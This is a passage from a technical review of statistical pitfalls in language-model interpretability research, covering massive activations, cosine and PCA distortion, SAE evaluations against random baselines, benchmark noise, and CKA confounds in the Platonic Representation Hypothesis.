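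The method does not assume that the latents are independent, which is an advantage over simple multiple testing, but its guarantee requires their distribution to be known. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the latents, although he says in his introduction that the approach does not assume normality. Gaussian variables are a poor substitute for SAE latents. The latent with the third-highest score was exactly zero on 95% of the sentences, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. The latents and their knockoffs are therefore not exchangeable, and the actual false discovery rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

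The results do not support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. The method may have missed real associations, and it counts a latent as null if it duplicates information in other latents, even if it tracks sentiment well. He interprets the most negative scores, down to −0.445, as signs of misleading latents, but chance alone would produce some negative scores. He used only one random seed, so his results don't show how much the list of 129 latents would change with new knockoffs.

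### The shape of the distribution

Gaussian assumptions are common because activations can look Gaussian. Conjecture plotted residual stream values in GPT-2 medium after the attention components of two blocks and found nearly Gaussian histograms with a few extreme outliers. It expected the bell shape from the central limit theorem, since each value is a sum of many contributions.

Several readers of Conjecture's post disputed this description. One found that curves with exponential tails fitted some of the histograms well and Gaussian curves did not. Another had usually found tails like a logistic distribution's, which resembles a Gaussian in the middle but produces more extreme values. In later fits to GPT-2 and Pythia models, the logistic distribution or others with heavy tails also mostly fitted best.

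These fits do not necessarily mean that individual coordinates have heavy tails, because a histogram that combines all coordinates mixes distributions of different widths. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian and 4.2 for a logistic distribution. If every coordinate were Gaussian, half with a standard deviation of 1 and half with 2.1, the combined histogram would also have a kurtosis of 4.2. Fitting each coordinate separately would show whether the coordinates themselves have heavy tails. With millions of values, a formal test will reject every simple distribution, so researchers should ask how large the misfit is and whether it affects their conclusion.

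Sparse features can also produce a nearly Gaussian histogram along a random direction, because many sparse contributions add up. The reader who favoured logistic tails had often seen skewed or two-peaked distributions along directions chosen for sparsity.

The outliers are harder to explain. In principle, one could rotate the residual stream, like the hidden layer of a deep linear network, without changing what the network computes. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that if the model had no preferred coordinates, a large feature should contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, where d is the width of the residual stream. For a width of 2,304, that is about 2%. Massive activations instead stay in the same few coordinates, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes.

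Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured the largest activations in 27 models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). The maximum was between about 100 and 1,000 in Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B. Model size alone did not predict the maximum. At the layers the researchers list, the maximum for Gemma 2 was about 3,000 in the model with 2 billion parameters, 1,700 in the one with 9 billion and 158,000 in the one with 27 billion.

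One unusual text can change a maximum, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement for four models on random subsets of 1,000 texts. The standard deviation of the maximum across repeats was at most about 10% of its mean. The outliers are therefore a stable property of each model, at least for this mixture of texts, and collecting more tokens will not remove them.

How massive activations form is less clear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer. Chen and colleagues saw such jumps in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but more gradual growth across the layers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma. They also found that the peak activation rose across four checkpoints of Ling-mini, from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes growth during training to weight decay, which continually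 shrinks a network's weights.

### When a few coordinates dominate

The cosine between two activations u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate,

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

so a large coordinate can dominate it. Take two unrelated vectors of width 2,304 whose coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their cosine is close to 0. If one coordinate has the value 48 in both vectors, the cosine rises to 0.5, and if it has the value 480, the cosine is 0.99.

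In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this problem in four early transformers. They calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine between random tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for at least 99% of that average. In the last layer of GPT-2, cosines computed without the top three coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. Researchers who used cosine to find similar tokens in that layer were therefore mostly comparing three coordinates. In Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, cosines computed without the top three coordinates explained 99% of the variance.

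The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not have correspondingly large effects on the models' predictions when Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero one at a time. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) repeats the warning about cosines for current models. The reference direction it studies has 10 to 23% of its squared length in twenty outlier coordinates, whereas any twenty would hold 0.8% if the squared length were spread evenly.

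Principal components are vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose activations have 2,304 coordinates, each with variance 1, except that one coordinate is 1,000 at the start token of each 512-token text. That coordinate's variance is then about 1,950, while the other 2,303 have a combined variance of 2,303. The first principal component would explain 46% of the total variance, but it would only separate start tokens from other tokens.

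Removing the start tokens would solve the problem in this example. Subtracting the mean removes a constant outlier, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, as Timkey and van Schijndel recommend, limits one that varies. Cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after this step. Cagnetta and Acevedo instead clipped activations to between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and repeated the measurement without clipping. Each of these adjustments slightly changes what is being measured, because a large coordinate may be part of how the network works. Reporting results both with and without the adjustment is therefore sensible.

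### Text that does not represent the question

Sampling more tokens from a corpus does not remove the error that arises when the corpus has a different mix of text from the one being studied. Suppose a latent fires on 2% of tokens in code and 0.1% in prose. It will fire on 0.48% of tokens in a corpus with 20% code, but on 0.14% in a corpus with 2% code. With millions of tokens, the sampling error in each figure is negligible, but the figures still differ by a factor of more than three.

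The interpretation of a unit, as well as its frequency, can change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often suggested a simple concept, but the concept was different when the sentences came from another dataset.

SAE latents can also give different results on different corpora. In Qwen3-8B, removing one persistent latent lowered the autocorrelation by about 7% on both The Pile (a broad collection of English text) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). Removing three lowered it by 20% on The Pile but 10% on WikiText. Cagnetta and Acevedo used the spread between the two corpora for the error bars on their layer-by-layer results. Two corpora are too few to estimate that spread reliably, but the spread is a more relevant measure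 of uncertainty than the sampling error within either corpus.

Reporting results separately for each type of text makes such differences visible. If researchers know the mix of text types they want to draw conclusions about, they can also reweight the results to match it. Neither method helps with types of text that are missing from the dataset. For instance, Enkhbayar's sentences all came from film reviews, so his 129 latents might predict sentiment only when people write about films.

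### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose researchers search 32,000 latents that have no real correlation with a label and pick the one with the strongest correlation in their sample. If the tests are independent, that correlation will typically be about 4.25 standard errors from zero. This is a correlation of 0.13 with 1,000 independent observations but only 0.001 with 19 million, so more data reduces the exaggeration. More data doesn't correct the p-value, however, because the selected correlation is still about 4.25 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002 if researchers don't account for the search.

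Some of the evidence in the knockoffs study has this flaw. Enkhbayar reports that the average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, and says that a ratio of 2 to 3 is usually considered meaningful. But he selected these latents for their high scores, and selecting the top 25% of pure Gaussian noise already gives a ratio of 2.0. He also reports that the two groups' averages differ by 1.79 standard deviations. Gaussian noise would give a difference of 2.7, so his figure is not evidence of real separation. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, and Enkhbayar gives no result for new ones.

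The solution is to choose latents, layers and thresholds on one part of the data and test them once on another, as Lin did when she compared the kernel with PCA. Each document should be entirely in one part, because tokens from the same document share a topic and style, and having them in both parts makes the test too easy. Researchers also have to avoid changing the analysis after seeing the test result, because that makes the test data part of the search.

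### Power laws over a short range

A power law y = Cx^(−a) is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, but many other curves look straight over a short range. Suppose the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are proportional to 1/(i + 10)², where i is the rank. For ranks 10 to 100, a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes explains about 99% of the variation and gives an exponent of about 1.5. The fitted exponent is about 0.5 for ranks 1 to 10 and about 1.9 for ranks 100 to 1,000.

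More tokens would make each eigenvalue more precise, but they would not change any of these exponents or extend the range. A model of width 768 has only 768 eigenvalues, so the range covers less than three powers of ten. The usable range is even shorter if the ends of the spectrum behave differently from the middle. When Conjecture computed the covariance between tokens in 100,000 text sequences, the spectrum followed a clear power law and then dropped sharply. The company suspected that the drop occurred because the rarest tokens had too few examples.

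Conjecture suggests that the power laws in a model's weights and activations reflect the one in its training text. To test this, researchers would have to compare the exponents, with realistic uncertainties, over a stated range. Ordinary regression on the logarithms usually underestimates the uncertainties, because it treats neighbouring points as independent and assumes the straight line is correct. A simple check is to fit several parts of the range separately. A stronger one is to fit a power law and alternatives, such as a curve with a shift or a floor, to one part of the range and see which best predicts the data over the next power of ten.

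The curve that best describes how the correlation between tokens falls with distance can decide between theories. It is typically a power law if text has a hierarchical structure, and an exponential if each token depends only on a few before it. But an exponential that falls towards a floor can look like a power law when measured at only a few distances. For example, the correlation 0.05 + 0.5e^(−τ/10), where τ is the distance in tokens, drops from 0.23 at a distance of 10 to 0.05 at a distance of 100, and a power law with exponent 0.67 fits those two points. Without the floor, the correlation would drop by a factor of about 8,000. The plateau that Cagnetta and Acevedo found in real activations is a floor of this kind.

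## Do learned dictionaries find more than random ones?

SAEs reconstruct activations fairly well, and people can often name what an SAE's latents respond to. Neither result is evidence of real features if a partly random dictionary, or an SAE trained on a network with random weights, does equally well. Several studies since 2025 have made these comparisons, and others have checked whether the scores are reliable enough to support conclusions.

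### Recovering known features

The most direct test uses artificial activations, because researchers then know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so both settings matched the data. For each true feature, they measured the cosine similarity with the most similar latent.

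In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. Matryoshka SAEs, which consist of nested dictionaries of increasing size, and JumpReLU SAEs did similarly badly. TopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients for each activation separately, recovered 99.9% of the features.

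A random dictionary puts the 67% in perspective. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the best-matching 20 of 3,200 random directions have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. Their sum has a component of 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the vector and one of about √(20 × 0.92) = 4.3 at right angles to it. If we scale the sum suitably, it explains

5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 0.63

of the vector's squared length. An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore barely better than what a crude rule achieves with directions that have nothing to do with the data.

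Korznikov and colleagues point out that learning a sparse dictionary is computationally hard in general and may not have a unique solution. TopK found the right directions from the same kind of data, so a lack of uniqueness does not seem to be the problem here. The other three methods failed in training, and the researchers suspect that their looser limits on sparsity allowed alternative solutions.

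In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. These percentages count every feature equally, but at these frequencies the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. So TopK mainly missed features that hardly ever occurred, while the other SAEs also missed many that occurred more often.

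The features in these tests were independent, which is unrealistic for text. On SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its average best cosine was 0.64 with 20 active latents, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which random vectors replace or constrain part of what an SAE normally learns:

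- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts only its threshold and its dictionary direction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

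All of these were trained on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 latents for Gemma.

The learned and random dictionaries were compared on four scores: explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a separate run used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, such as sentiment or programming language. The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the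 language spoken there.

The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but these scores come from different baselines. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. The abstract does not name the baseline for the interpretability score, but it is probably the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.88 in the main text. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, so picking the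 best baseline for each score makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is.

The statistical tests are also less favourable to the baselines than the abstract suggests. Across both Gemma layers, the Llama layer and two types of SAE, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Trained SAEs and the baselines may still differ in the other comparisons, because each test used only three random seeds. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69 is about −0.03 to 0.08.

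The editing score is also hard to interpret because it averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B collapsed in training. It explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On that model, there is barely any difference in editing score between a good dictionary and a useless one. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE and the soft-frozen decoder both score well above 0.5, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to the score for changing nothing.

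### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder performs best of the three, so the argument depends heavily on whether its directions are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within the permitted region around any of the 73,728 starting points is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the baseline can represent particular features only by luck.

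The calculation concerns near-perfect alignment, however. Let r be the starting direction of a latent and u any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

which satisfies the constraint, because its cosine with r is 0.8. Its cosine with u is 0.6. This is about 30 times the typical overlap of two random directions in this model. Several latents can do better together. If ten latents with unrelated starting points all move towards u in this way, their sum has a component of 6 along u and about 2.5 in other directions, which gives a cosine of 0.92.

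The researchers also tried stricter limits. In the table, the first row is the frozen decoder with directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, like the starting points of the soft-frozen decoder. (The frozen decoder in the previous table had random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which improved its reconstructions.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with u | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
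|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing scores change between 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison with the frozen decoder is at least as informative. Letting the directions move slightly raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, so learning the directions improves both reconstruction and editing. Only probing works about as well with fixed random directions as with partly learned ones.

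The soft-frozen baseline may also be closer to ordinary training than its name suggests. After a tenth of its training steps, an unconstrained JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, and the cosines between its directions and their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8. By the end of training, explained variance had risen only to 0.86. The researchers take this as a sign that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction through small adjustments. It also means that the soft-frozen decoder is more like an SAE early in training than like a random dictionary.

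Both decoder baselines keep a fully trained encoder, which determines when and how strongly each latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on these activations, so a high score for a frozen decoder still reflects learned activation patterns. The frozen encoder is therefore the proper null model for these two measures. It did much worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while trained latents averaged 0.90. Its probing score of 0.64 is more troubling for users of that benchmark. A concept such as the language of a text changes activations in many directions, so some of the tens of thousands of random projections will separate it reasonably well.

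### SAEs trained on random networks

Another null model keeps the SAE intact and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active latents, for each of these versions of a model:

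- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE. To score each explanation, it read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens fitted the explanation, a task known as fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower relative to the trained ones. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models the researchers checked. Explained variance was also more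 similar between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control.

The control explains much of this. It destroys the link between a token and its embedding, and the latents are no longer interpretable. The other versions keep that link, as the random BERT did, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular tokens. In the randomised models, Heap and colleagues found latents for "tasks", for "small" and for the "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark".

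A short calculation shows why sparse structure survives random weights. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. After multiplication by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so it is just as sparse, and only the directions are new. Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. Its outputs were fairly easy to compress into a sparse code, even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks might therefore add sparsity as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

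One of their measurements did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated what share pₜ of its total activation fell on each distinct token t, and took the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Entropy was generally lower in the randomised models and did not show this increase.

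High entropy is a useful sign of abstraction only when the latent also has a good explanation. Latents in the control had high entropy too, but they responded to many unrelated tokens and nobody could explain them. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B had both high entropy and a good explanation, while in the randomised versions, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations. Averaging the interpretability scores hides this difference.

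### Shortcuts in explanation scores

These results depend on the assumption that an interpretability score measures how well an explanation fits a latent. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 random SAE latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of latents. Most of the texts that activated a latent were 17-token excerpts with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.979 without using any explanation. The language models that were given the explanations achieved 0.838.

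Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring software, though it is somewhat uncertain which version was used. If the marks on negative examples were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens, is unaffected by this uncertainty and scored 0.969.

The language models do not necessarily use these shortcuts. They rarely followed the position rule when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such examples per model. Chen also tested another score, in which a model predicts from the explanation where a latent is active. For 49 latents, scores on the centred excerpts and on excerpts cut at random positions had a rank correlation of 0.73. The average score was 0.48 on the centred excerpts and 0.33 on the others, but there is no good evidence that the centring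 changed which latents looked best.

Results on the excerpts cut at random positions also show that explanations contain real information. Predictions made from the correct explanations had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between latents. The difference was smaller but still clear for an open model with 8 billion parameters (0.194 against 0.019).

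The shortcuts probably don't explain the similarity between trained and random transformers. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on delphi, an open-source program in which Chen found similar cues. If their examples contained these cues, the control's examples did too, and a model relying on them would have scored well on the control, but the score there was near chance.

### Do SAEs help with detecting concepts?

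SAEs can also be judged by whether they are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with five standard methods applied directly to activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They used 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results.

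With plenty of balanced data from Gemma-2-9B, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This is not very surprising, because latents are computed from the activation and cannot contain information that it lacks. SAE probes also gave no improvement on average with very unequal classes or with scarce data, even though latents should help when there are few labels, since one correct latent can replace a search through thousands of dimensions. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes showed no benefit in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

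They also generalised worse in many cases when the test data differed from the training data. One latent that seemed to represent living rooms was largely specific to English. Its AUROC for detecting the phrase "living room" was 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may explain it. When both the SAE probes and the baselines used only the last token, the SAE probes did better in 2.2% of comparisons. That share rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use it too.

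SAEs did have one success, in finding labelling errors in a standard grammar dataset. A latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with some of the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also exposed such errors, but on examples that three language models judged to be mislabelled, the single latent was considerably more accurate than probes trained on the faulty labels.

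These comparisons are good evidence that current SAEs are a poor choice for most detection tasks. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has sparse features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect list of its features might offer little advantage over logistic regression.

### Noise in the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests and the source of several scores used by Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. When two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those five results before one can be confident that the SAEs differ.

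| Score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing, single best latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing, single best latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Editing, overall | 0.004 |
| Editing, success at changing the chosen fact | 0.075 |

On the usual five datasets, the gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is too small to establish with one run of each. The 113-dataset version of the probing evaluation, which builds on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, could detect a gap about a ninth the size of the smallest one the usual version can detect. Repeating the frozen baselines on it would take little compute and would test whether trained directions help with probing.

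A test with low noise can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether the SAEs with better scores also recovered the features better. For features common enough for the SAEs to learn, probing scores had rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 with how closely the latents matched the true directions. But the scores reached a ceiling before the latents matched the features closely. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the average cosine between matched latents and features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

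Two other tests failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal, which measures whether switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off latents damages one probe without damaging related ones. At the usual setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with recovery. When many latents were switched off at once, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test. He could not check tests of interpretability and editing this way, because artificial activations come with no text or language model.

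Even the better tests are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Among four variants of the same architecture, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants clearly larger than the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If researchers train each variant only once, a difference in their scores may come only from the seed.

### Features or metrics?

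These results are evidence against the metrics, but they do not refute the idea that language models have sparse features. The artificial activations were built from sparse features, so an SAE's failure to find them is evidence about SAEs, not about whether language models have such features. Latents that detect tokens in a random transformer are real features of its input, but they are not evidence of anything the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

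The case for sparse features still becomes weaker, because interpretable latents and good reconstructions were a large part of it.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the dictionary represents features through groups of latents, so tests of single latents underestimate it. Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the probing test with the five best latents for each concept. In BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained dictionary scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80, a larger gap than for single latents, which gives the reply some support. But researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, and SAEs lose much of their appeal if their latents can be defended only as groups.

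Learned dictionaries do better in some comparisons. Compared with the trained SAE, the soft-frozen decoder left about 45% more variance unexplained, and the frozen decoder left almost three times as much. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which interpretability scores distinguished trained from random models, and a study of chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

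Agreement between training runs could be another test. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, which critics usually count against the method. Random dictionaries would share almost none, because the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. So the shared 30% must reflect something in the activations, although it could be as simple as token identity. Training several SAEs on the same randomised transformer would show how much of the agreement doesn't depend on what the language model has learned.

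## Do the representations of different models converge?

Two dictionaries trained on the same network may agree only because both track the identity of tokens. A language model and an image model have no tokens in common, so any agreement between them must have another source. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that such agreement exists and grows as models improve. They hypothesized that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, a theory of activations could describe one common representation instead of a separate one for each model.

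### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. If a best representation exists, large models are more likely to be able to express it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should make large models less likely to use their spare capacity for idiosyncratic representations.

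They also derive convergence exactly for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of events. A model sees each event through one kind of observation, such as an image or a caption, and learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of two activations becomes

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. An image model and a language model then arrive at the same inner products.

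Real captions omit much of what an image shows, and some sentences are hard to picture, such as the paper's own counterexample, "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect missing information to limit how similar models can become. The derivation also covers only this kind of contrastive training, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token.

### Two measures of similarity

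Researchers cannot compare the coordinates of two models directly, because the coordinates have no common meaning and the widths may differ. They compare relations between inputs instead. Let X and Y be the activations of two models for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and is high if pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other.

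The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the k inputs closest to each input i, which form the set N(i):

mutual nearest neighbours = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The two measures can disagree completely. In this example, each model represents six texts by a single number, so CKA equals the squared correlation, and k is 1.

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 | CKA with A | Neighbours shared with A |
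|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 | 0.25 | 100% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 0.67 | 0% |

Model B keeps each pair together but rearranges the pairs, which lowers CKA. Model C roughly preserves the overall layout but gives every text a different nearest neighbour.

For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and k = 10. They averaged each language model's activations over the tokens of a caption, compared its layers with those of an image model, and kept the best score. Language models that predicted text better also matched the image models better. The highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared on average 1.6 of 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

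In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

### How width and depth raise the score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two confounders, width and depth. Either can raise a model's similarity scores without any real increase in similarity, and larger models are usually both wider and deeper.

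To see the effect of width, suppose X and Y are unrelated and each has d independent coordinates with variance 1. Dividing XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY by n turns them into covariance matrices and leaves CKA unchanged. The true covariances between the two models are all zero, but each estimate from n inputs has a mean square of about 1/n. The numerator of CKA sums the squares of d² such estimates, so it is about d²/n.

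Each model's own covariance matrix contains the same kind of noise. It has d diagonal entries close to 1 and about d² other entries with a mean square of 1/n, so its squared norm is about d + d²/n. The denominator is the product of two such norms, which gives

expected CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

Two unrelated models of width d = 4,096 have an expected CKA of 0.80 when compared on 1,024 inputs. At a width of 768, the expected CKA is 0.43. Real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and this effective dimension replaces d in the calculation, so the actual baseline is usually lower.

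The same noise makes real similarity hard to detect. If the true CKA is 0.25, the expected estimate at a width of 4,096 is about (0.25 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.85, barely above the 0.80 expected for unrelated models.

A larger sample removes this problem. With a million independent inputs, the baseline at a width of 4,096 falls to 0.004. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has the problem, because its baseline is k/(n − 1) at any width.

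Deeper models tend to get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. If the scores of unrelated layers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the best of 144 is typically 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 1,920 is 3.4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

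As in other cases of multiple testing, using more inputs reduces the exaggeration but does not correct a p-value that ignores the search. For the nearest-neighbour score, the exaggeration is already small at 1,024 inputs. If inputs contribute independently, the score's standard deviation for unrelated models is about 0.001, so the best of 1,920 pairs would score about 0.013, far below 0.16.

### Permutation calibration

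Gröger and colleagues correct for both confounders by repeating the whole comparison on shuffled data:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and record the best score, s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model, so that each image meets a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Calculate all the similarities again and record the best one.
4. Repeat the last two steps at least 200 times.
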